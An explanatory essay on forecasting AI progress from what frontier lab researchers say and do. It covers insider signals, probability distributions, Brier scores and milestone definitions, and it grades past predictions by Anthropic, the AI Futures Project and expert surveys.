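# Forecasting the Course of AI from What Frontier Researchers Say and Do

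## What frontier researchers signal and why forecasters listen

Forecasting AI from the signals of frontier researchers means using what the people who build AI say and do to estimate when it will reach some further level of ability. Frontier researchers work at frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A signal is anything these researchers say or do that may carry information about where AI is going. Most signals are informal and come from interviews, posts, staff polls, open letters and resignations rather than structured surveys or forecasting exercises.

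Insiders and the wider field can differ by decades on when human-level AI will arrive. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count leaders of frontier laboratories among the credible forecasters who expect it within one to four years, while respondents to the large survey of AI researchers that they cite gave even odds of it arriving by 2047. (Language models drafted most of the text, and the human team checked it.) An outsider has to judge whether the insiders know something the others do not, overrate their own work, or are selling it.

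### What staff can see

Anthropic's post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) opens by acknowledging that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI companies. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that outsiders struggle to judge how fast the research is moving because most of it happens inside the labs.

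Staff at AI companies see new models before the public does. In early November 2026 Anthropic had three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Its employees were already working with the most capable internal model while the public used older ones. Staff also have unpublished data. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI models can do, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic that autumn. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces METR's list of what it saw: unreleased models' scores on internal benchmarks (standard tests of ability), training compute by domain, staff surveys, and the company's forecasts of how a future model would score. Other companies hold similar material. For METR's *Frontier Risk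 Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave the evaluators access to its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning text that a model writes before its answer.

Computing power is a less obvious advantage. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, in a post that thezvi quotes, guessed that AI companies run their models with "like 10,000x more compute" than ordinary users. His figure is only a guess, but the companies surely do use more. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. A model that can make many attempts at a problem and check them gets further than the same model answering once, so employees may see a model's abilities differently from customers who use the same model.

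Even with all this access, the evidence can be ambiguous. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sarma and colleagues note more broadly that people with similar training, working in the same organisation with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. They also cite research in which the pooled forecasts of skilled generalists match or beat those of experts, at least on well-specified questions.

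Still, outsiders do change their forecasts when they get inside information. The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress, brought its dates for fully automated AI research forward into 2027 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), and named METR's investigation as the biggest single reason. thezvi was surprised that this was news to anyone, because people inside the laboratories had been saying much the same in public for some time. In his view, anyone who made a large update in November had been wrong to discount them earlier. Whether that is fair depends on how often such people have been right, and on how likely they were to say the same thing even if it weren't true.

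### The kinds of signal

A dated forecast names an event and a time. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) paraphrases Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying in March 2025 that AI would write all code for software engineers within a year. Such a forecast is useful mainly because people can see if it fails. A company target looks similar but mixes what the company expects with what it wants, as in OpenAI's aim, mentioned by The Indian Express, of building an AI researcher by March 2028.

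Remarks without a date are far more common than dated ones and much harder to use. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that recursive self-improvement, meaning an AI system that designs its own successor without human help, "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". The Decoder picked out that line as the core of the company's message. The claim may be true, but no outcome would clearly refute it, because nobody has said what date institutions are prepared for.

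Some of the most informative signals concern the present. In a report on its own work, Anthropic stated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. According to Mint, "leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. To predict a date from this figure, a forecaster has to assume how the share will grow.

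Staff polls collect the impressions of many insiders. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model reported in informal Slack polls and interviews that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Flawed questions can make a poll unreliable, even if it feels more solid than one person's remark. When Anthropic used a staff survey as evidence in its February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that the summary had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and asked for a bigger sample and finer response options.

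People also send signals through their actions. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking the companies to let staff raise concerns about risk in public. It contained no forecast, but forecasters can learn from who signed it and what they thought worth signing for. Daniel Kokotajlo had resigned from OpenAI two months earlier, saying he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built human-level AI. He now forecasts with the AI Futures Project. A resignation usually costs the person salary and often equity, which makes it harder to dismiss as talk, but it may be better evidence about the person's trust in management than about the speed of progress.

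Companies' actions can also hint at what they expect. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. A company that expected little to change would have less reason to do this, although Anthropic might also want to reassure regulators or customers.

What a company withholds is the hardest signal to interpret. Before the November investigation came out, Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the material could speed up other AI developers. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, McCandlish accepted that the cuts make the work harder to check but defended them as the right trade-off. If Anthropic's stated reason is the real one, the cuts are weak evidence that it has found something worth copying, though ordinary commercial secrecy would look much the same from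 outside.

### A forecast is a distribution over dates

A proper forecast spreads probability over all the years in which an event might happen and leaves some for the possibility that it never does, though people talk about forecasts as single years ("she thinks 2030"). The following forecast, for the arrival of an AI milestone, is invented.

| Arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
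| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 16% | 24% |
| 2029 | 12% | 36% |
| 2030 | 9% | 45% |
| 2031 | 7% | 52% |
| 2032–2035 | 18% (4.5% a year) | 70% |
| 2036–2045 | 20% (2% a year) | 90% |
| later, or never | 10% | 100% |

The mode, or modal forecast, is the most likely year, 2028. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. It falls in 2031, when the running total passes 50%. The 90th percentile, the date by which the forecaster is 90% sure the event will have happened, is the end of 2045.

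One person could honestly give any of these three answers to describe the same opinion, even though they span seventeen years. They differ because the distribution is lopsided, since the milestone cannot arrive in the past but could be delayed for decades. The mode is also a weak prediction. Someone with this distribution thinks there is a 76% chance that 2028 will end without the milestone. A newspaper that compares one person's mode with another person's median may therefore report a disagreement that doesn't exist.

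Forecasters often give the cumulative probability of a milestone for only one or two dates, which leaves the rest of the probability curve unspecified. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that one of his group's milestones would arrive before 2029, which puts his median at the end of 2028. By November, Lifland and colleagues were giving chances of 35 to 65% that a more demanding milestone would arrive before 2028.

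### Scoring a forecaster

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, and it takes many forecasts to judge. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of a hundred events and about seventy of them occur, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level.

The Brier score grades forecasts of yes-or-no events. Take the stated probability, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), square the gap, and average over all the forecasts. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. Suppose someone makes three forecasts about the coming year:

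- 90% that a certain laboratory releases a new flagship model. It does: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01.
- 70% that some model passes a certain benchmark. None does: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.
- 20% that a certain executive resigns. She stays: (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04.

The average is 0.54 / 3 = 0.18. Answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25, so this forecaster's answers added some information. A forecaster who leaned the same way but said 100%, 100% and 0% would have scored (0 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.33, because squaring the errors penalizes confident misses heavily. The score also rewards more than calibration. If half of all events happen, someone who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which events will happen.

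The same method works for forecasts of dates once they are split into yes-or-no questions. For example, the invented distribution above gives a 24% chance that the milestone arrives by the end of 2028. That forecast would score (0.24 − 1)² ≈ 0.58 if the milestone arrived by then, and about 0.06 if it did not.

No such scores exist for human-level AI. Sarma and colleagues say the most important limitation of expert surveys is that experts have no track record of predicting this event, however much they know about AI systems. Experts can be scored only on smaller, nearer-term questions, and how well skill on those carries over to human-level AI is an open question.

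### Milestones and yardsticks

A milestone is a defined level of AI capability whose arrival date people forecast. The most famous and vaguest milestone is AGI, artificial general intelligence, which is roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive work. OpenAI's founding charter refers instead to most economically valuable work. Some surveys have used machines that do most human professions as well as a typical person, and one research group built a psychological test battery on which GPT-4 scored 27% of the way to AGI and GPT-5 57%. Sarma and colleagues, who collect these definitions, show that forecasts depend heavily on which one is used. The 2047 median was for machines that outperform humans at every task; in the same survey, the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Forecasters may also mean different stages, since a system can exist inside a company well before its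 customers use it, and longer still before it affects employment figures. So an engineer who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

The AI Futures Project tries for something sharper by asking what a company would choose:

- An automated coder exists when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
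- A superhuman AI researcher exists when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI.

The second is harder because research takes more than code. Somebody also has to decide which experiments should get scarce computing power. The level above both is what Lifland and colleagues call top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which beats the best human experts at virtually all tasks. These definitions are clearer than "AGI", but no company is likely to face the choice in such a stark form, so judging whether a milestone has been reached will take argument as well as observation.

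Two measures track progress between milestones. One is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains the problem this addresses. AI models soon ace each new benchmark, and scores on its harder replacement can't be compared with the old ones. METR therefore pooled tasks of very different difficulty, from software steps that take a few seconds to research problems that take an expert eight hours, and used the time human experts need as a common scale. Models succeed less often on tasks that take humans longer, and a model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%.

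A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the model's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, the record in December 2025, but only 27 minutes at 80%. Neither figure measures how long the model itself works or shows that it could do a person's job for that long. Second Thoughts warned in particular against reading an arrival date for AGI off the trend line, noting that by 2018 language models beat people on a reading-comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks.

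The other yardstick is the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score per model. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates an ability for every model and a difficulty for every benchmark, choosing the values that best reproduce the observed results. Two models can then share a scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks, provided results from enough other models link those benchmarks. Anthropic keeps its own version, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*. Few results connect the internal data to the public data, so nobody can directly compare scores on the two indexes.

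### Forecasts and scenarios

A scenario is a coherent account of one way events could go, with causes, actors and a sequence. People use it alongside other scenarios. A forecast estimates how probable something is. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, is a scenario, although many readers took its title for a prediction.

Adding detail to a scenario makes it more vivid but less likely. If a scenario has five steps, and each has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has about a 17% chance (0.7⁵). It can still be useful for showing how events connect and what people would need to have ready. Sarma and colleagues note that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and they recommend treating AGI forecasts the same way. Readers make a mistake when they treat a scenario's vividness as confidence in its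 date.

Turning signals into forecasts and scenarios takes several steps, in roughly this order. Forecasters first write down exactly what the researcher claimed and look up how earlier claims of that sort turned out. They then judge the source's access and motives, and check the claim against any available measurements. They change a probability only after these checks, and they state by how much. They build several scenarios around the result, and revise the scenarios and probabilities as new signals come in. They also decide what to do before the outcome is known, because it is usually too late to act afterwards.

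## Turning a statement into a claim that can be checked

To record what a researcher claimed, a forecaster can rewrite the statement in five fields:

- milestone: what has to exist or happen, and how anyone could tell
- date: when it will have happened by
- probability: how sure the speaker is
- conditions: what the speaker assumes will not get in the way, such as a war or a pause in development
- basis: the evidence the speaker gives, if any

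Few speakers fill in all five entries. The forecaster should mark the blank ones and keep any guesses at them visibly separate, so that nobody later praises or blames the speaker for a number the forecaster supplied.

The blogger jessicata collects AI predictions every year on the forum LessWrong, and two of them show how much the milestone field matters. The researcher Andrew Critch gave a 75% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, which he defined as AI that can replace humans at lower cost in most jobs, weighted by how much power the jobs carry. The journalist Kevin Roose predicted, probably for 2026 or 2027, that at least one AI company would *claim* to have built AGI, a prediction that a press release could fulfill.

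### Powerful AI by early 2027

In March 2025 Anthropic sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan and published a summary on its website. In the summary Anthropic wrote that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. The record looks like this:

| Field | What Anthropic gave | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | AI that matches Nobel laureates in most disciplines, uses any digital interface, works alone for hours, days or weeks, and controls physical equipment digitally | Which jobs such AI could take over; whether an unreleased system counts |
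| Date | Late 2026 or early 2027 | When "early 2027" ends |
| Probability | "we expect" | A number |
| Conditions | None | Whether a war, a new law or a voluntary pause would excuse a miss |
| Basis | Its latest models' gains and, in the full submission, "current research trajectories" | Which trend, and how it leads to that date |

In late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, tried to make Anthropic's prediction specific enough to check in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He started from Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which describes millions of copies of an AI working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He argued that AI like that should be able to carry out AI research and development, do the remote scientific work of almost any single company or laboratory in most relevant fields, and do the vast majority of remote white-collar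 jobs, all with little or no human help. If AI plainly can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, he counts the prediction as failed. That deadline allows two extra months, since he reads "early 2027" as the first third of the year. He also thinks AI research is the easiest of the three to judge, at least for people who work at the AI companies.

Someone else could set a lower standard. A commenter on jessicata's list pointed out that Anthropic mentioned tasks lasting up to weeks, whereas Nobel-level discoveries take years. On that reading, the AI has to match what a laureate does in a week or so, but doesn't have to make a discovery worth the prize. Greenblatt's version follows Amodei's essay more closely, but it is still an interpretation, and he asked to be corrected if he had it wrong.

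The probability is harder to determine because Anthropic and Amodei phrased the forecast differently each time. Anthropic's (2025) submission says that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", which is weaker than the summary's wording and allows most of an extra year. The page before says without qualification that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which means by January 2029. The summary credits the date to Amodei's essay, but Greenblatt found that the essay says only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. Four days after the submission, Amodei took questions at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy think tank. In the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he says with "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confidence that Nobel-level AI will arrive in two, three or maybe four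 years.

Nearly all of these statements are consistent with a forecast of perhaps 25 or 30% by mid-2027 and 75 or 80% by early 2029. The exception is "We expect", the wording that jessicata and Greenblatt both quote. The probability assigned to the claim strongly affects its score. If powerful AI has not arrived by July 2027, a forecast of 25% gets a Brier score of 0.06, one of 50% gets 0.25, and one of 80% gets 0.64. Greenblatt, whose own forecast was 6%, assumed 50% and added that a calibrated forecaster misses half of such forecasts, so this miss alone shouldn't change anyone's view very much.

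He wanted earlier predictions to check, but Anthropic had made hardly any. So he compressed the sequence of events in *AI 2027* to about 60% of its length, which gave a path that ends in powerful AI in March 2027. On this path, AI makes research engineers 1.8 times as fast by March 2026 and five times as fast by September, and fully automates their work by December. He himself expected a speedup of only about 1.75 times by the end of 2026.

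That expectation may look too low now. Lifland and colleagues read METR's November 2026 findings as implying that AI had sped up Anthropic's overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Greenblatt had estimated that even engineers working ten times faster would speed up overall progress by about that much. METR's estimate is uncertain, and AI may be helping with research as well as engineering. Still, his 6% dates from 2025, and the deadline has not passed.

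### Ninety percent of the code

At the same event, Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of the code, saying "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...". He was surer of the first prediction than of the second. Fortune (2025) left out the "may" in a photo caption, which reported him as saying that AI will be writing all code by the same time next year, and Shibu's paraphrase left it out too. A forecaster who works from press reports would record a much bolder claim than he made.

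The forecast has a clear date, between 10 June and 10 September 2025, but Amodei did not say whose code he meant or how to count it. His phrase "what we are finding" suggests Anthropic's own code, although he was answering a question about jobs across the economy.

If he meant all code everywhere, he was badly wrong. Six months later The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, which graded the prediction F and estimated that AI wrote about 40% of all code and 20 to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's digest of industry surveys is weak evidence, but a survey by the software company Sonar supports the same conclusion. According to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), the 1,149 professionals surveyed estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025.

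Greenblatt gave Amodei the benefit of the doubt by looking only at Anthropic. For Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, he reviewed Amodei's later remarks and talked to Anthropic employees. In an interview with Salesforce head Marc Benioff, Amodei had called the prediction "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then said when Benioff pressed him that it held on many teams but "not uniformly". Greenblatt judged the prediction false. He estimated that AIs wrote about 50% of merged code (code added to a shared codebase), and 90% on a minority of teams. He thought the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if scripts that are run once and thrown away also count.

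jessicata called it false "in the relevant sense", on the grounds that the number of lines is not a relevant measure. A commenter replied that it is a natural measure of how much code there is, whatever its faults as a measure of productivity. After a year the technology blog Daring Fireball, in *Claim Chowder* (2026), was more forgiving, and thought Amodei wrong only in having put it too glibly.

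Newer figures help establish when the remark came true at Anthropic, if it did. They come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's stock-market prospectus as summarised in Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), and Google's chief executive, cited by EconoTimes.

| Code counted | When | AI's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, merged lines | October 2025 | about 50% | Redwood Research |
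| Anthropic, merged code | May 2026 | over 80% | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, "contributions" | September 2026 | over 90% | Infobae |
| Google, new code | autumn 2025 | 50% | EconoTimes |
| Google, new code | April 2026 | 75% | EconoTimes |

Assuming that "over 80%" means less than 90%, Anthropic crossed the 90% line between May and September 2026, 14 to 18 months after Amodei predicted it would take three to six. Greenblatt had guessed nine to fifteen months, so he may also have been slightly early. These dates are uncertain because the prospectus does not define "contribution", and Anthropic acknowledges in it that outsiders have not verified several of its operating figures.

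Offhand remarks are even less reliable. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, put the company's share at "pretty much 100%", according to Fortune (2026), but Anthropic's published figure for May was "more than 80%". A forecaster who has both an offhand remark and a figure that comes with a definition should use the figure.

A high share of AI-written code is also weak evidence of how much faster the work goes. Suppose an engineer writes 100 lines a day, and AI adds 900 lines of disposable scripts that nobody would otherwise have written. AI's share is 90%, but the engineer's important work has not sped up. Greenblatt noted that Anthropic staff in 2025 reported speedups of only 20 to 40% when AI was probably already writing most of the merged code.

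### Small changes of wording

Survey respondents all read the same definition, but their answers still depend heavily on how the question describes the milestone. The 2023 AI Impacts survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al.), asked when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and when they could do so for every *occupation*. The median answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. People who answered about occupations had first considered particular jobs, which may have brought obstacles to mind, but nobody has shown that this explains the gap.

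A single ambiguous word can also make a claim hard to check. In the 2012–2013 survey reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom defined their milestone as a machine that can do "most human professions" as well as a typical person. They later wished they had specified whether "most" meant most professions on a list or the professions in which most people work, since AI could meet one definition long before the other.

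How researchers summarise the answers also matters. When Müller and Bostrom asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, the median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081. Respondents could answer as late as the year 5000, so a few very late answers pulled up the mean. Both figures leave out respondents who ticked "never", as one in six did on the 90% question.

Words for probability are at least as ambiguous. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA analyst Sherman Kent described a 1951 intelligence estimate that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". He asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Readers also misinterpret such words. In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (2014), Budescu, Por and colleagues gave people in 24 countries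 sentences from climate reports that used terms such as "very likely", which the IPCC defines as above 90%. People took these terms to mean something closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their interpretations were more accurate when the numbers appeared next to the words.

People at AI companies often use such phrases. In jessicata's list, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, calls it "near guaranteed" that models will be able to automate any white-collar job by 2027 or 2028, and also "near guaranteed" by the end of the decade. If both meant 95%, the extra years would not make automation any more likely. He probably meant a lower probability for the earlier date, but he didn't say how much lower. A forecaster can use a range instead of a single number (say, 50 to 80% for "we expect") and check whether any conclusion changes between its two ends.

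### How much of the disagreement is about definitions

Current forecasts range from 2027 to 2050 and beyond, partly because forecasters are predicting different things. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts, published a median of 2050 for AGI in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but that milestone covers only AI research. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review of the field, includes "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so readers could take it as agreement with Lifland and colleagues about automated research, or as a far bolder claim than the expert panel's.

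The conditions differ too. The panel's median date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. That makes the overall chance of AGI by 2050 roughly 40% (0.8 × 0.5). Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. If, for example, they gave the milestone a 70% chance in 2027 on that assumption, and thought there was a 30% chance of a slowdown that would rule it out, their overall chance would be 49% (0.7 × 0.7). Both conditions make the headline date earlier than it would be in an unconditional forecast.

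The AI Futures Project's higher milestone, top-expert-dominating AI, is a closer match for the panel's AGI because it is about as demanding. Lifland and colleagues give it a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the panel gave something similar about a 40% chance by 2050. Matching the definitions therefore moves the AI Futures dates by perhaps a year and leaves a gap of around two decades.

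The panel answered in April and May, months before METR's findings came out, which explains part of that gap. The panel's question also requires most of its members to agree that AGI exists, which could take a while. But much of the gap is probably real disagreement about what happens after AI can do AI research. Lifland and colleagues think that automated research would speed up progress so much that AI would soon be better than experts at nearly everything else. Greenblatt, who also takes fast progress seriously, thought in 2025 that getting from fully automated engineering to powerful AI could take one to four years, and that the last few missing skills could be especially hard to train. Someone who expects even longer delays at that stage can accept every figure from inside Anthropic and still put AGI in the 2040s.

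### Targets

OpenAI presented an automated AI researcher by March 2028 as a goal, though it resembles the forecasts in this range. Redwood Research quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the dates are "internal goals and goal timelines" that the company plans around, and that they may be quite wrong. Greenblatt couldn't tell how much of this was prediction and how much was ambition.

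A company can sensibly choose a target date that it has only a 30% chance of meeting, if a tight deadline makes people work faster, or one that it is 90% sure of meeting, if a miss would upset investors. So the forecaster should write "target" in the probability field instead of a number until somebody at the company gives one. OpenAI's target of March 2028 for an automated researcher is still some evidence, because OpenAI presumably doesn't think the date is hopeless, and it will direct staff and computing power towards the goal, which makes success more likely. The milestone also needs its own definition, because OpenAI could decide that it has an automated researcher well before its systems meet the AI Futures Project's definition of a superhuman AI researcher.

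## How past forecasts about AI turned out

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s. By 2012, researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, had collected 257 published predictions about the field, 95 of which included a date. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) compared those 95. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the year assigned a 50% chance if the forecaster gave probabilities.

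Experts made 62 of the predictions, and journalists, writers and amateurs made the other 33. The most common prediction in both groups was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, which 21 of the experts (34%) and 13 of the non-experts (39%) expected. The experts' predictions often differed from one another by fifty years. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and they had looked much like the rest when people made them. Only 12 of the 55 predictors whose lifespan Armstrong and Sotala could estimate expected AI within five years of their own death, which counts against the popular theory that people tend to predict AI will arrive around the time they die.

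These numbers show that the experts disagreed, so most of them must have been wrong by a lot, but they don't show in which direction. Most of the dates had not yet come. A prediction of "16 to 25 years" made in 2012 meant 2028 to 2037, which many forecasters would accept today. The comparison with non-experts is also doubtful. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) cited errors in the analysis and added that laypeople may have copied their dates from experts.

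Armstrong and Sotala had a better reason to distrust the predicted dates for human-level AI. Studies find that experts judge well when they quickly learn whether they were right, and people who predict human-level AI get no such feedback.

### Near-term milestones

In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or writing good Python code. For each task, the researchers estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In February 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities judged that AI had managed 10 of the tasks. The researchers' median answers had implied about 9 by then.

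The Brier score was 0.21. It had been 0.19 until a commenter persuaded the reviewer to change two verdicts, on StarCraft and on explaining moves in a game. A score of 0.21 seems only slightly better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, and it is close to the roughly 0.22 from giving every task the same 28% chance (9 out of 32). The researchers got the overall pace right, but on this scoring they showed little skill at predicting which tasks would come first.

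The scoring was hard on the researchers, though, because it counted any chance between 10% and 50% as 10%. AI managed six of the 24 tasks in that bottom group. Rethink Priorities also scored altered versions of the forecasts. The researchers would have scored 0.26 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected it 1.5 times sooner. Shuffling the forecasts among the tasks gave 0.31, so the order in which they expected AI to manage the tasks was somewhat informative. AI had advanced faster than they expected in text and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

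The commenter who had challenged the StarCraft verdict suspected that the researchers had just been lucky. When AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, researchers predicted that AI would take about five years to reach several milestones that ChatGPT reached within months, and at least one that AI had already reached. This supports the commenter's suspicion, since a group with real forecasting skill would be unlikely to lose it in six years.

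Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament also gave low probabilities to the AI results that followed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 169 participants, including experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions). Of the 38 questions resolved by 2025, four were about AI benchmarks: three on language models' test scores and one on a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Across these four, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Superforecasters had given the Olympiad gold, which AI systems reached in July 2025, a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%.

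The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so they were not cautious about all technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend.

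### What people expected of 2025

In late 2024 the AI Digest, a publication that explains AI trends, asked its readers to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the answers of 421 people. The respondents were unusual in that half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030.

| Question | When asked | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
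|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
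| Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts are impressive, but OpenAI's o3 appeared while the survey was open and raised the best FrontierMath score to 24%. That made 40% a much safer guess for respondents who answered afterward.

The largest error was on revenue, which respondents underestimated. The survey's starting figure was a few months out of date, and the correct figure was about $6.4 billion, but the outdated figure explains only part of the error. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct figure, but it grew 4.8-fold. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who came third, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too bullish about benchmarks and much too bearish about revenue.

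Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better at forecasting the next year's benchmarks than those who gave later dates. Accuracy on such short-run forecasts is therefore little help in deciding whose view of the 2030s to trust. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risks.

### Grading *AI 2027*

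*AI 2027* contained enough numerical predictions for its authors to check them over time. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compared each quantity's actual progress with its progress in the scenario. A result of 1 means progress was on schedule, and 0.5 means it was half as fast. Overall, actual progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace.

The scenario's individual predictions varied a lot in accuracy. It predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%, a gain about a fifth as large as predicted. OpenAI's revenue reached roughly $20 billion a year, compared with the $18 billion the scenario predicted. The company's valuation reached $500 billion in October, while the scenario predicted June.

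The 65% depends on the method of averaging. Weighting each category of prediction equally gives 58 to 66%. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives higher figures, a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them were about computing power, where the scenario was mostly on schedule. The authors prefer the lower figures because they think the real uncertainty is about what AI can do with a given amount of computing. That's reasonable, but they were grading their own work, and an outsider could defend anything from 58 to 84%.

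Two items show how fragile such grades are. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of one of the forecasting group's April 2025 trajectories, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the group's originally published curve, which contained an error. The prediction about how much AI speeds up AI research was graded at just 17% of the predicted pace, mostly because the graders had lowered their estimate of the starting speedup, as one of them explained in a comment on Second Thoughts.

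Later in 2026 the group raised its estimate to 70 to 90%. Some of the rise came from the graders dropping old benchmark and computing predictions from the list, so it doesn't measure acceleration alone. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period. Todd also points out that it described its authors' modal forecast, which was earlier than their median, so they expected the real world to lag behind it somewhat.

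Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, had already made largely accurate forecasts in a 2021 post called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists its few errors. American limits on chip exports to China came in late 2022, not mid-2024 as he predicted, and AI beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025. He was also too pessimistic about society, expecting a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen.

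### The expert panel and the METR staff poll

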